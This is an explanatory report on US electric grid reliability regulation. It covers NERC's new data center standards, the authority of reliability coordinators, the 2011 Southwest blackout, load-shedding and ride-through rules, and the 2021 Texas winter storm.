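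NERC expects about 79,500 MW of data center load in the United States by the end of 2027. A 50 MW threshold covers 86% of that load, and a 75 MW threshold would cover 80%. The 14% that NERC leaves out is about 11,300 MW, not far below FirstEnergy's total demand on the day of the 2003 blackout. Registering the many smaller sites that make up this remainder would add a lot of paperwork for a modest gain, provided that they do not disconnect together, as solar plants can.

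The proposal contains three new standards:

| Standard | Subject | Existing rules that it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| CLO-001 | Connection, studies and data for models | Rules for connecting facilities to the grid and for checking models of them |
| CLO-002 | Operating data and communications | Rules on exchanging data, on communication between control rooms and on working with reliability coordinators |
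| CLO-003 | Coordination of protection settings, and recording of disturbances | Rules on protection systems and disturbance monitors |

NERC also revised two existing standards on connecting new facilities, so that a data center would not break two rules with a single lapse.

The drafters worked quickly because they reused so much existing language. The team began writing in May and published its drafts in August, with 30 days for comments. By October 15 the standards had passed their final ballot (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC submitted its proposal to FERC in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*). In early December the proposal was not yet binding. Brinckman had estimated in August that FERC would approve it in the first quarter of 2027.

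NERC's first standards for data centers would give grid operators better models of the sites, better contact with their control rooms and better records of what happened after a disturbance. NERC has left the most difficult question, how the sites must perform during a disturbance, for the next phase, with a standard planned for 2027.

### The price in time

NERC took about eight months to get from an authorized request to a filing on data centers, and just over a year to respond to Order 901 on ride-through. Both are much faster than the 21.7 months it took in its early years. The data center standards were faster partly because the drafters could copy so much of them, but the comparison still suggests that deadlines and a credible fallback have fixed the worst of the problem FERC complained about in 2010.

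Most of the remaining delay comes before or after the ballot. NERC began analyzing the data center events in 2022, and no standard on them will be binding before 2027. For most of that time, no one had asked for a standard. Companies also need time to comply after a standard is approved. In Order 901, issued in 2023, FERC said only that it expected all the resulting standards to be enforceable "well in advance of 2030".

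A faster vote would not help much with either delay, but NERC is trying to speed it up anyway. It found that some companies resist new standards because they fear penalties while they are still learning to comply, and in 2024 it proposed a grace period after certain standards take effect. According to the *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) from ReliabilityFirst, one of the regional entities, NERC has also proposed changes to the manual that governs the whole process, and members were due to vote on them in the second half of October 2026.

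Drafting standards through NERC takes time, but it gives FERC rules written by people who know the equipment, without FERC having to employ them all. Otherwise FERC would have had to find out for itself which old solar plants could not meet a ride-through requirement, or how many data centers fall between 50 and 75 MW. If FERC wrote the standards, it would still need the industry's data and have to hear its objections, so it might not save much time. The companies are heard before a rule binds them, although critics of self-regulation would describe their role in drafting and voting as regulatory capture.

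The arrangement depends on FERC being willing to use its power. Left to themselves, the voters in 2008 rejected a modest duty to share information, and NERC's committee was ready to drop it. The standard on how data centers must behave during a disturbance will be a harder test than anything in the November filing, because it could require owners to change equipment at existing sites. A similar requirement for solar and wind plants divided the voters in 2024.

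## Who may give orders in real time

An operator with an overloaded line may have only minutes to respond, too little time to write a reliability standard, which takes months. NERC has no control room and takes no part in the response. Instead, the reliability coordinator, an operator that watches a wide area usually spanning several companies' networks, can order those companies to act.

Transmission operators and balancing authorities rank below the coordinator. In a notice about the rules for coordinators, FERC (2026) put the US numbers at 12 reliability coordinators, 97 balancing authorities and 166 transmission operators. One organization can hold several of these roles.

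### The duty to obey

NERC's *Standard IRO-001-4 Reliability Coordination* (2017) requires transmission operators, balancing authorities, generator operators and distribution providers to carry out their reliability coordinator's operating instructions, which are commands to change or preserve the state of equipment. A company may refuse only if the instruction is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements, and it must then tell the coordinator that it cannot comply. Cost is not a valid reason to refuse, so a power station told to cut its output must do so even if it loses money.

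The duty to follow instructions also applies outside emergencies. NERC's 2014 draft of the standard gives the example of a coordinator deciding that a line must stay in service. If instructions were binding only in emergencies, an operator who didn't want to comply could dispute whether there was one.

The next level down has similar powers. Under NERC's *Transmission Operations*, the current standard for that level, a transmission operator and a balancing authority can instruct each other, and both can instruct power stations. A power station may therefore take orders from three control rooms, including the coordinator's. The coordinator is above the other two and can settle a conflict between them.

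Most of a coordinator's work is watching operating limits. A system operating limit might cap the power on a group of lines so that the grid would survive the next contingency. A limit is an interconnection reliability operating limit (IROL) if exceeding it could cause a cascade, instability or uncontrolled separation across a wide area. When an IROL is exceeded, operators must get back below it within the time set for that limit, which is never more than 30 minutes. Coordinators must have procedures ready to keep the grid within its IROLs and must start them as soon as their studies predict a problem. Transmission operators must make sure someone assesses the state of their system at least every 30 minutes.

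### One line in Arizona

At 15:27 on September 8, 2011, a technician at an Arizona substation lost his place in a list of switching steps, skipped two of them and opened a switch that was still carrying current. The arc caused a short circuit, and relays disconnected a 500-kilovolt line carrying 1,391 MW west toward San Diego. The line, run by the utility Arizona Public Service (APS), had disconnected in July without causing a cascade, and under the N-1 criterion the grid should always have been able to survive its loss. Eleven minutes after the line disconnected in September, about 2.7 million customers in Arizona, southern California and the Mexican state of Baja California had no power.

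FERC and NERC (2012) reconstructed the event in a joint report. Power reached the San Diego area by three parallel routes. The southern route was the Arizona line. The northern route, Path 44, was five 230-kilovolt lines running south from the San Onofre nuclear plant. The third ran between them, through the smaller networks of the Imperial Irrigation District (IID), a utility in the desert east of San Diego, and the Western Area Power Administration, a federal agency. When the southern route went out of service, about three quarters of its power moved to Path 44 and the rest went through the smaller networks.

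Path 44 had a protection scheme that would cut San Diego off from the north if the current stayed above 8,000 amps. Nobody was monitoring that threshold, and failures in the smaller networks pushed the current steadily toward it.

| Time | Event | Current on Path 44 afterwards (amps) |
|---|---|---|
| 15:27:39 | The Arizona line disconnects | 5,900 |
| 15:28:16 | IID's two Coachella Valley transformers disconnect within a second of each other | 6,600 |
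| 15:32:10 | IID's Ramon transformer disconnects, and voltage collapses in the north of its network | Up to 7,800, settling at 7,200 |
| 15:35:40 to 15:37:41 | Transformers and a small power plant disconnect in and around Yuma, Arizona | 7,800 |
| 15:37:55 | An IID line disconnects, leaving IID dependent on San Diego | 8,400 |
| 15:37:58 | An automatic scheme shuts down 432 MW of generation in Mexico | 9,500 |
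| 15:38:02 | The same scheme opens the line between IID and San Diego | 8,700 |
| 15:38:21 | The protection scheme cuts San Diego off from the north | None |

San Diego, Yuma and Baja California now formed an island with far too little generation. Automatic equipment disconnected up to three quarters of the San Diego utility's demand within 1.3 seconds, but generators were shutting down at the same time, and the whole island was dark 17 seconds after it formed.

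The scheme that shut down the Mexican generators was meant to protect a transformer in IID's network. In the investigators' simulation, if the scheme had only opened the line and left the generators running, the current on Path 44 would have settled at about 7,730 amps, and San Diego would probably have kept its power. None of the companies had studied how the two schemes would interact.

An order to disconnect customers might also have helped. San Diego's utility estimated that it could have disconnected about 240 MW in two to two and a half minutes, but nobody told it to. The report equates 8,000 amps with 3,100 MW, so 240 MW is roughly 620 amps. Disconnecting that much would have lowered the last reading before the separation from 8,700 amps to about 8,080, still slightly too high, so the order would have had to come early enough for the utility to disconnect more. Instead, the California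 Independent System Operator (CAISO), which ran most of the state's high-voltage grid, called on generators that needed 10 to 20 minutes to start. Its operators knew that Path 44 was above its normal limit and thought they had 30 minutes to fix it.

### What the neighbors could not see

The best chance to prevent the blackout came 44 minutes before the Arizona line failed. IID's contingency analysis software, which simulates the effect of the next loss, showed that if one Coachella Valley transformer disconnected, the other would overload enough for its relays to disconnect it too. The operator did not have that display open, and the software had no audible alarm. IID might not have acted even if the operator had seen the warning, because its practice was to wait for the first loss and then start more generation. That practice avoids running generators that may not be needed, but IID's fastest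 turbines took about 10 minutes to reach full power, and the relays disconnected both transformers in less than 40 seconds.

IID's neighbors had gaps of their own, and so did its view of them:

- APS did no next-day studies. Its contingency analysis was not working, so its operators relied on a manual of scenarios that engineers had studied in advance.
- IID could see only one or two points beyond its own network and did not learn in real time that the Arizona line was out. Its study for the day assumed that more than 600 MW of generation in Mexico was running, although the plant was down for maintenance.
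- CAISO could not see that IID's transformers had disconnected.
- The Western Area Power Administration had lost its contingency analysis more than half an hour before the event and had not told the coordinator.

Some of this information was easy to find, such as the Mexican outage, which CAISO had posted on its public website. Companies reported planned outages to the coordinator but could not see one another's reports. The coordinator had drafted a confidentiality agreement so that they could share such data, but fewer than 30 of about 100 organizations had signed it when the report was nearly finished. APS told investigators that other operators' concerns about the power market had made it hard to learn which generators were out.

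The Western Electricity Coordinating Council (WECC) was both the coordinator for the West and the regional entity that enforced NERC's standards there. Its operators had the widest view, and one of them noticed the Coachella Valley transformers disconnect, but he was concentrating on the Arizona line, which APS had promised to restore within minutes. APS was mistaken, because the two ends of the line were too far out of step to reconnect safely. WECC issued no instructions during the eleven minutes.

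WECC had four operators on duty for the entire Western Interconnection, two in Washington State and two in Colorado. As alarms multiplied and companies phoned for information, the operator who was supposed to be running studies had to stop and help answer calls. The metering on the Coachella Valley transformers had gone off scale three seconds after the Arizona line failed, so neither WECC nor IID had accurate readings. WECC also had no alarm to warn of the separation scheme on Path 44.

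WECC's preparation had also been weak. Its computer model included the IID transformers, but WECC had not marked them for active monitoring because their lower-voltage side was at 92 kilovolts, below the 100-kilovolt threshold for most of NERC's standards. The model also listed their impedance at half the value in WECC's planning model. When WECC reran its study for September 8 with the actual power transfers between areas, it found that losing the Arizona line would disconnect the transformers.

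WECC also did not recognize any IROLs. Western operators believed no such limits would exist if they stayed within conditions they had already studied. Just before the blackout, the Arizona line was at 78% of its limit and Path 44 was at 59%. Both looked safe, but the loss of the line alone started a cascade, so the official limits were wrong.

WECC therefore had the authority it needed, but did not know which orders to give. Its existence may have made some operators less careful. Several transmission operators, including APS, told investigators that next-day studies were, or should be, the coordinator's job. But WECC's studies depended on what those operators reported to it, and were never meant to replace the operators' own.

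### New duties to share information

The joint report made 27 recommendations. According to WECC's *September 8, 2011 Outage Event Response*, NERC's chief executive then sent a letter in July 2012 raising eight broader concerns. NERC later rewrote the standards for coordinators and transmission operators, and FERC approved a set of standards with more precise duties in *Order No. 817* (2015).

Under the current version of *Transmission Operations*, an operator must obtain the data it has determined it needs about equipment outside its area, including low-voltage equipment. It must warn its coordinator and the neighbors it knows will be affected if its operations could cause an emergency. It must also tell them when its monitoring or analysis tools go out of service for 30 minutes or more, a requirement that would have covered the Western Area Power Administration's failure in 2011. Coordinators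 can specify the data they need, and the companies that hold the data must supply them. Another standard requires coordinators to have a way to notify their operators when real-time alarms fail, as FirstEnergy's did in 2003.

These duties would have closed most of the gaps in 2011, but the rule on outside data has a weakness. Each operator decides what data it needs, and IID's own studies for September 8 showed no danger from the Arizona line, so IID would have needed a better study to learn that it needed the outside data. The time limits are also long compared with the event, which could have started and finished between two of the half-hourly assessments. NERC has since revised the data rules again, and Texas RE lists the new versions as enforceable from April 2029.

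### Separating the coordinator from the enforcer

WECC kept its two roles in separate parts of the organization, but the joint report criticized both. It recommended that the coordinator reconsider its staffing and its limits, and that the regional entity organize better seasonal studies. If the regional entity had investigated the blackout, it would have had to judge its colleagues' decisions, and any serious finding would have damaged its own organization. A coordinator also needs companies to call as soon as something goes wrong, and they may hesitate if the same organization can penalize them for what they report.

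In 2014 WECC moved the coordinator into a separate company, Peak Reliability, which had its own board. Peak served the whole Western Interconnection except Alberta. In 2018 CAISO announced that it would leave Peak, act as its own coordinator and offer the service to others. Peak then decided to close, and it shut down at the end of 2019.

The western utilities could now choose among coordinators. The trade publication RTO Insider reported that CAISO was set to coordinate most of the region. Other utilities chose the Southwest Power Pool (SPP), a grid operator based in Arkansas, and the Canadian utility BC Hydro became the coordinator for British Columbia. Each new coordinator needed NERC's certification. SPP's began with a visit from about two dozen industry representatives, according to RTO Insider.

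The breakup of Peak left coordination separate from enforcement, but it created another possible conflict. CAISO and SPP also run electricity markets, and a coordinator that competes for customers has a reason to keep them happy, even though it may have to give them expensive orders. The safeguard is that a company's duty to obey comes from a NERC standard, not its contract, so changing coordinators does not weaken that duty.

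### Several coordinators in one interconnection

WECC (2026) counts four reliability coordinators in the Western Interconnection. NERC's *Reliability Coordinators* (2022) lists 17 in the United States and Canada. About a dozen of those are in the Eastern Interconnection, and Texas and Québec have one each. SPP works in both the Eastern and Western Interconnections.

Power crosses the boundaries between these coordinators as easily as it crosses those between utilities, so NERC requires them to coordinate their operating procedures and work out a response when their IROLs differ. In the West, they must also develop a common method for modeling the grid, which addresses one of the main failures of 2011. When operators' limits differ, the rule in *Transmission Operations* is to use the most restrictive one.

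NERC's *Coordination Among Reliability Coordinators* applies a similar principle to emergencies. If one coordinator sees an emergency in its area and a neighboring coordinator thinks there is none, the first must draw up a plan and the neighbor must carry out its part unless that would violate safety, equipment or legal requirements. The coordinators may act on a false alarm, but the rule prevents them from using up the available time in discussion, as AEP and PJM did in 2003.

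Experience does not clearly favor a single coordinator. MISO and PJM had no joint procedure in 2003, which is evidence against dividing the work. But in 2011 the West had one coordinator for almost the whole interconnection, and it missed the danger. With several coordinators, more people watch each area, but managing each flow across a boundary requires two organizations to have compatible models and current data. They can act together if they have agreed on limits and plans beforehand. During a cascade as fast as the one in 2011, they would have little time to reach an agreement, and the emergency rule works only if at least one of them has noticed the emergency.

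## Automatic rules that stop a failure from spreading

When a large generator shuts down without warning, the grid has to respond faster than an operator can. Engineers therefore install equipment that acts automatically, using settings that companies work out years in advance. Relays disconnect a faulty line or generator. If demand is still well above supply, other relays disconnect customers until the two match. If the network breaks apart anyway, some of the pieces may be able to keep running as islands.

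All of these actions disconnect something, which puts more strain on whatever is still connected. A badly set relay can therefore spread a failure instead of containing it. Four NERC standards deal with this problem:

| Standard | Equipment | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| PRC-023 | Relays on transmission lines | Do not open a line just because it is carrying a heavy load |
| PRC-006 | Relays that disconnect customers | Correct a shortage of up to 25% of demand |
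| PRC-024 | Protection on conventional generators | Do not disconnect the generator while frequency and voltage are within set limits |
| PRC-029 | Solar, battery and most wind plants | Stay connected and keep operating within set limits |

### Telling a fault from an overload

A relay should open a line at once after a short circuit, because the current can wreck equipment and pull down the voltage over a wide area. An overloaded line can usually stay in service for the minutes it takes to heat up and sag, which gives an operator time to shift generation or disconnect customers. In 2003 operators lost that time because relays reacted to overloads as if they were short circuits.

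PRC-023 deals with "loadability", which FERC's *Transmission Relay Loadability Reliability Standard* defines as the ability of relays "to refrain from operating under load conditions". The sixth version of NERC's standard lets owners choose among 13 criteria for each end of a line. Under one, a relay must not operate at or below 150% of the line's highest seasonal rating, using the rating for about four hours of loading. Owners must test this with the voltage at 85% of normal, since a strained grid often has low voltage as well as high current.

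At 85% of normal voltage and 150% of rated current, the relay measures an impedance that is 0.85/1.5, or 57%, of its value at full load. The relay must not trip at that reading, but it must still detect a distant short circuit. It can distinguish the two because impedance also has an angle, which depends on how far the current lags behind the voltage. The standard sets this angle at 30 degrees for the test, and a fault on a high-voltage line typically produces a much larger angle.

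The Sammis-Star line in Ohio was carrying just over 120% of its emergency rating when its relay disconnected it. A relay that met the 150% criterion would probably have left the line in service if the voltage had not dropped too far. FirstEnergy's operators would then have had more time to act, but the line would have kept heating, and they would still have had to notice the overload without working alarms.

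### How fast the frequency falls

Relays on individual lines cannot fix a shortage of generation, which slows the grid's spinning machines and lowers the frequency. The energy stored in these machines is proportional to the square of their speed:

$$E = HS\left(\frac{f}{f_0}\right)^2$$

*S* is the power that the generators supply, *f*₀ is the normal frequency, and *H* is the number of seconds for which the machines could supply that power from their stored energy alone. If a share Δ*P* of the supply disappears, the machines lose energy at a rate of Δ*P* × *S*. Differentiating the formula near the normal frequency gives:

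$$\frac{2HS}{f_0}\,\frac{df}{dt} = -\Delta P\,S \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{df}{dt} = -\frac{f_0\,\Delta P}{2H}$$

For a loss of 5% with *H* at 4 seconds, the frequency falls at 60 × 0.05/8 = 0.375 Hz per second. It reaches 59.3 Hz, where many grids start to disconnect customers, in about 1.9 seconds. Control room operators cannot diagnose the problem and telephone an order in that time.

This calculation assumes that nothing responds. On a healthy grid, generators with spare capacity raise their output within seconds, and motors use less power as they slow. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, kept at least 2,300 MW of reserves for this in 2021, an amount based on losing two large power sources at once. Large customers that had agreed to disconnect automatically at 59.7 Hz could provide up to 60% of those reserves. The calculation describes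 what happens once such reserves have run out.

Four seconds is a realistic value for *H*. FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021) puts the energy stored in ERCOT's spinning machines at 254 to 349 gigawatt-seconds. Dividing that by a demand of about 62 gigawatts gives roughly 4 to 6 seconds. Solar panels and batteries have no spinning mass, so *H* tends to fall as they replace turbines, and halving *H* would halve the time available.

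### Disconnecting customers in steps

Under-frequency load shedding automatically disconnects blocks of customers when the grid's frequency falls below set thresholds. Each relay measures the frequency at its own location and opens the breaker on its own circuit, typically half a second after the frequency crosses the threshold. It does not need a signal from a control room or any other relay.

The table shows ERCOT's rules in February 2021 and how long a generator had to stay connected before its own protection could shut it down.

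| Frequency (Hz) | Customers disconnected, as a minimum share of demand | Minimum time before a generator may disconnect |
|---|---|---|
| Above 59.4 | None | No limit |
| 59.4 | None | 9 minutes |
| 59.3 | 5% | 9 minutes |
| 58.9 | 15% | 9 minutes |
| 58.5 | 25% | 9 minutes |
| 58.4 | 25% | 30 seconds |
| 58.0 | 25% | 2 seconds |
| 57.5 | 25% | None |

The percentages are cumulative, and hospitals, police stations and other critical customers are exempt. All three blocks are disconnected before the frequency falls to the level at which the generators' nine minutes drop to thirty seconds, so that customers lose power before the grid loses more generators. In the 5% loss example, the frequency would reach about 59.1 Hz before the breakers opened. Disconnecting the first block would then eliminate the shortage and stop the fall, but returning the frequency to 60 Hz would require more generation.

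A larger shortage is much harder to handle. On the same assumptions, a 25% loss would make the frequency fall by 1.875 Hz per second and pass all three thresholds before the first block had disconnected. By the time disconnecting the third block restored the balance, the frequency would be about 57.9 Hz, low enough that a generator may disconnect after two seconds. Other responses would slow the fall in practice. Even so, the thresholds alone are not enough to tell whether a program works.

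NERC's standard *Automatic Underfrequency Load Shedding* (PRC-006) requires planning coordinators, the organizations that study a wide area's network in advance, to simulate their load-shedding programs at least every five years. Each program must handle a generation shortfall of up to 25% of demand. The frequency must stay within set curves for 60 seconds or until it settles between 59.3 and 60.7 Hz.

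Disconnecting customers also unloads the power lines, which can push the voltage too high. The cores of transformers and generators overheat when the voltage is high relative to the frequency, so PRC-006 limits that ratio to 1.18 times normal for two seconds and 1.10 times for 45 seconds. PRC-029 allows solar and wind plants to disconnect when the ratio exceeds the same limits, so a shedding program that stays within them should not trigger those disconnections. But load shedding is the wrong remedy if high voltage is already the main problem, as it was in the 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal.

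Companies have to agree on the steps beforehand because their relays all respond to practically the same frequency. Suppose two utilities of equal size must each shed 5% of their demand at 59.3 Hz, but one has not installed the relays. Total demand then falls by only 2.5%. If the shortage is larger than that, the frequency keeps dropping and the other utility's relays disconnect a second block of customers, while the utility without relays keeps all of its own customers connected.

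Shedding too much load is also dangerous, because the surplus power drives the frequency up, which may also cause generators to disconnect. The grid operator SPP therefore sets a range for each step. Its larger utilities must have disconnected a total of 10–25% of forecast peak demand by the time the frequency falls to 59.3 Hz, 20–35% by 59.0 Hz, and 30–45% by 58.7 Hz. Most utilities in the neighboring MISO area use the same three frequency thresholds, although a few small municipal ones would disconnect all their customers in a single step.

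PRC-006 requires transmission owners and distribution companies to install the relays that the program assigns to them. Some distribution companies have duties under the standard only because they own such relays. Both kinds of company can comment on a program before it becomes final, and the coordinator must answer in writing but need not agree. Coordinators have less power over one another. When a likely island covers several of their areas, they may adopt one design, assess their designs jointly, or each do their own study and send the others recommendations.

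### Running as an island

Islanding, the separation of part of a network so that it runs on its own, can protect both sides. The healthy side no longer has to supply the failing side, and the failing side may survive if it can balance its own supply and demand. In 2011 the automatic separation scheme on Path 44 cut San Diego off from the north. The Los Angeles area kept its power, while San Diego and neighboring areas of California, Arizona and Mexico lost theirs.

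PRC-006 requires planning coordinators to identify where the grid might split into islands, using past events and computer studies. They must also plan for any area that a relay scheme would separate on purpose, and for the whole region or interconnection as a single island. The load-shedding program has to work in all of these cases.

An area with 1,000 MW of demand and 800 MW of generation has a shortage of 20%, which is within the 25% limit, so its relays should be able to correct it. If the area normally imports 400 MW, separation leaves it 40% short, and the standard does not require a program that could correct a shortage that large. Even very heavy shedding may fail if generators are disconnecting at the same time, as happened in San Diego.

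When an island's frequency falls far enough to trigger the relays, the coordinator has a year to assess how the equipment and the program performed. If it finds shortcomings, it must study the design again within two years of the event. When coordinators share an island, they must coordinate their assessments and report any differences they cannot resolve, which reduces the risk that they blame each other for relay failures.

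### Keeping generators connected

Load shedding works only if the generators stay connected. Their owners have good reason to protect them, because running a turbine at the wrong speed can damage its blades, and some manufacturers limit how long a turbine may run that way over its lifetime. But a generator that disconnects at low frequency makes the shortage worse for the others.

PRC-024 covers synchronous generators, the conventional kind that spin in step with the grid, along with some older types of wind turbine. NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings for Synchronous Generators* defines a "no trip zone" of frequencies and durations in which protection must not disconnect the machine. In the Eastern Interconnection, a generator's protection must allow it to run indefinitely above 59.5 Hz. From there down to 57.8 Hz, where it may disconnect at once, the minimum time in seconds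 is:

$$t = 10^{\,1.7373f - 100.116}$$

The standard requires a generator's protection to leave it connected for about 30 minutes at 59.5 Hz, 4 minutes at 59.0 Hz and 33 seconds at 58.5 Hz. Outside these limits, the owner may disconnect the generator but does not have to. Owners can get an exception for equipment that cannot meet the limits if they document the problem and tell the planners within 30 days. The standard also exempts protection on auxiliary equipment, so a power station could comply and still shut down because one of its pumps had stopped.

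Rules about protection settings are not enough for plants that connect through inverters. FERC's *Reliability Standards for Frequency and Voltage Protection Settings and Ride-Through* (2025) notes that most of these plants' inverters track the grid within milliseconds and react almost instantly. Some respond to a disturbance by cutting their output or pausing, which deprives the grid of power while the plant stays connected. PRC-029 therefore requires the plant to keep operating as well as stay connected.

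NERC's *Frequency and Voltage Ride-through Requirements for Inverter-based Resources* sets these limits:

- A plant must run continuously between 58.8 and 61.2 Hz, and for 299 seconds if the frequency goes beyond that range but stays between 57.0 and 61.8 Hz. These duties apply as long as the frequency changes by no more than 5 Hz per second.
- If the voltage drops below 90% of normal, a solar or battery plant must stay connected for 6 seconds. The time falls to 3 seconds below 70%, 1.2 seconds below 50% and 0.32 seconds below 25%. Most wind plants have shorter limits for some of these dips.
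- Below 10% of normal voltage, a plant may pause if it would otherwise disconnect. It must start feeding current again within five cycles of the voltage recovering above that level. Once the voltage is back in its normal range, the plant has one second to restore its earlier output, or as much as the sun or wind allows.

Plants may not base these decisions on a single instantaneous measurement, because a fault can badly distort the waveform for a moment. A plant may also disconnect after more than four voltage disturbances in ten seconds, since each one strains the equipment.

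Owners must show that the plant's design meets the limits and keep recordings of how the plant behaved in actual disturbances. NERC rates a design failure as a lower-severity violation and a failure in operation as a severe one. This difference makes sense because a plant's settings can look correct on paper while another part of its controls shuts it down.

### Texas after 1 a.m.

Early on February 15, 2021, the ERCOT grid came close to a complete blackout because cold weather had disabled power plants and their fuel supplies. Texas is its own interconnection, so generators in other states could not help hold up its frequency. SPP and MISO, which are in the much larger Eastern Interconnection, were also short of power that morning, but the frequency there stayed within its normal range.

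By 1:07 a.m. ERCOT's reserves were down to 1,761 MW. Four minutes later it told some of the large customers who had agreed to disconnect automatically to do so at once. That cut demand by 423 MW but used up some of the automatic reserve. At 1:18 a generator producing only 133 MW, about 0.2% of demand, shut down, and the frequency dropped by 0.031 Hz because the other generators had so little spare capacity. ERCOT then began to order utilities to disconnect customers by hand. FERC and NERC reconstructed the next 42 minutes:

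| Time (a.m.) | Event | Total ordered off (MW) | Frequency (Hz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:20 | ERCOT orders 1,000 MW of customers disconnected | 1,000 | 59.944 |
| 1:26 | The frequency recovers | 1,000 | 60.001 |
| 1:45 | After more than 1,500 MW of further generator losses, ERCOT orders another 1,000 MW | 2,000 | 59.820 |
| 1:49 | Five generators have stopped in five minutes, a loss of 1,712 MW | 2,000 | 59.504 |
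| 1:50 | ERCOT orders another 3,000 MW | 5,000 | 59.496 |
| 1:51 | The generators' nine-minute timers start | 5,000 | Below 59.4 |
| 1:54 | The frequency reaches its lowest point, and relays disconnect about 276 MW | 5,000 | 59.304 |
| 1:55 | ERCOT orders another 3,500 MW | 8,500 | 59.306 |
| 1:55 | The frequency climbs out of the timers' range | 8,500 | 59.401 |
| 2:00 | ERCOT orders another 2,000 MW | 10,500 | Rising |
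| 2:02 | The frequency returns to normal | 10,500 | Above 60.0 |

The ERCOT grid's frequency was below 59.4 Hz for 4 minutes and 23 seconds. If it had stayed there for another 4 minutes and 37 seconds, about 17,000 MW of generation, or about 28% of what the remaining generators were producing, could have disconnected, potentially blacking out the whole grid. The automatic relays covered only about 25% of demand, so they might not have made up the loss even if all of them had worked.

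ERCOT's rules had a gap between 59.4 Hz, where the generators' timers started, and 59.3 Hz, where the first block of customers was due to disconnect. The frequency stayed almost exactly in that gap for those four minutes. The first block was about 3,100 MW, but less than a tenth of it disconnected, because the frequency stopped just short of the threshold and only a few relays operated. The automatic scheme would have stopped a steeper fall, but it could not raise the frequency out of a range where the generators had only nine minutes left.

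The operators had to shed load manually, and their orders took time to carry out. Demand was 61,469 MW at 1:50, when ERCOT ordered 3,000 MW disconnected, and it had not fallen by 1:54, when it was 61,590 MW. By 2:09 it was down to 54,775 MW. Manual shedding worked because the plants failed one after another, so the frequency fell slowly. It took 19 minutes to fall from 59.978 Hz to its lowest point, a drop that would take about two seconds in the example of a sudden 5% loss.

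Some generators went offline even though the nine-minute timers never ran out. T&D World's *ERCOT Files Preliminary Report with Texas Regulators on February Extreme Weather Event* says that ERCOT attributed 1,260 MW of the capacity unavailable on the morning of February 16 to frequency, which suggests that some plants were more sensitive than the grid's rules assumed.

FERC and NERC also considered what would have happened if a large generator had failed while reserves were low. The frequency would probably have dropped through 59.3 Hz, and the relays would have disconnected 5% of demand in addition to any cuts the operators had already ordered. Together, these cuts might have caused high voltage or pushed the frequency well above 60 Hz, which could have shut down more generators. FERC and NERC concluded that only a detailed simulation could show how far the blackout would have spread.

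Manual and automatic shedding also draw on the same circuits. By that evening ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW disconnected. Utilities were supposed to leave at least 25% of demand for the automatic relays and keep critical customers connected, so they ran short of other circuits to rotate and disconnected some of those reserved for the relays. The relays cannot shed a circuit that is already off, so the grid was losing automatic protection while it was still short of power.

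### When equipment cannot stay on

No single protection setting is right for every device. If a relay waits too long after a fault, the equipment may burn, but if a generator disconnects too early, others have to carry its load. The owner pays for a damaged turbine or inverter, while an early disconnection affects everyone on the network. Owners who chose their own settings would therefore tend to disconnect too early. The NERC standards set the minimum disturbance that equipment must stay connected through and let owners protect it from anything more severe.

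That minimum is expensive for plants whose hardware cannot meet it. PRC-029 lets the owner of an existing plant apply for an exemption if new software or settings would not solve the problem. The exemption covers only the limits that the hardware cannot meet, and it ends when the owner replaces that hardware.

The wind developer Ørsted asked FERC to send the standard back to NERC, arguing that the requirements could delay or cancel projects and leave the grid with less generation. Louisiana's utility regulator worried instead that the exemptions favored old plants and weakened reliability. FERC approved the standard but told NERC to consider relief for projects already under development and for certain plants that connect through direct-current lines. All other projects would have to comply in full. Ørsted's concern about losing new generation was reasonable, but a plant that disconnects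 during a fault is of little use when the grid most needs it.

The standard took effect on October 1, 2026, but many plants may not meet it yet. According to ReliabilityFirst's *RF Compliance Program Update Letter* (2026), there are too few qualified manufacturers and vendors to do all the work in time, so NERC has told enforcement staff how to use discretion with owners who miss the deadline for the design requirements. Owners have until October 2027 to submit exemption requests, and NERC must report to FERC on the effect of the exemptions 18 months later. In the meantime, when coordinators simulate load shedding under PRC-006, they have to account for generators that disconnect early, because the relays may have to disconnect more customers to compensate.

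## Winter Storm Uri and the limits of jurisdiction

In the early hours of February 15, 2021, ERCOT's operators kept the Texas grid from collapsing by disconnecting customers. They then had to continue the blackouts for nearly three days because too many power plants that had failed during Winter Storm Uri stayed out of service. NERC had rules for relays, operators and load shedding, but none requiring power plants to work in freezing weather. It also had no authority over the gas wells that many of those plants depended on.

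### Why the plants failed

FERC and NERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages* (2021) counts 1,045 generating units in Texas and the south central states that broke down, ran below capacity or failed to start between February 8 and 20. From the morning of February 15 to the afternoon of February 17, ERCOT was missing an average of 34,000 MW of generating capacity, equal to nearly half of its record winter demand.

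The units failed 4,124 times. Freezing caused 44.2% of the failures, and fuel problems, nearly all involving natural gas, caused 31.4%. Mechanical and electrical faults made up another 21%. These became more common as the temperature fell, so the cold probably contributed to many of them too. Of the units that failed, 58% burned gas and 27% were wind plants.

Many southern power plants stand in the open air because an enclosed building would overheat in summer. Their owners have to protect exposed pipes and instruments with insulation, electric heating cables and wind breaks. Temperatures during the storm fell as much as 40 to 50°F below normal, but 81% of the freezing failures happened at temperatures within the plants' own stated design limits. In the region, 78 units had no winterization plan.

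ERCOT had ordered 20,000 MW of customer load disconnected by the evening of February 15, and SPP and MISO together disconnected up to 3,418 MW more. Combined, these outages were the largest controlled blackout in US history. More than 4.5 million people in Texas lost power, some for as long as four days. Analysts at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the cost to the state's economy at $80 billion to $130 billion.

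FERC and NERC put the death toll at 210 or more, with most deaths connected to the power cuts. People died of hypothermia, carbon monoxide poisoning and medical conditions that the cold made worse. Texas later raised its official count to 246, according to *2021 Texas winter storm*, a page on the power systems reference site PS-Wiki. Official counts can miss deaths that nobody links to a storm at the time, such as a heart attack in an unheated house, so the true number may well be higher.

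SPP was also missing an average of 20,000 MW of generation for more than four days, yet its blackouts totaled only a little over four hours. It and MISO could import power from states farther east that the cold had not reached, and the flow into MISO peaked at nearly 13,000 MW. ERCOT's ties to its neighbors can bring in at most 1,220 MW. Larger ties would have helped only if they reached beyond SPP, which had no power to spare.

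### What federal law covers in Texas

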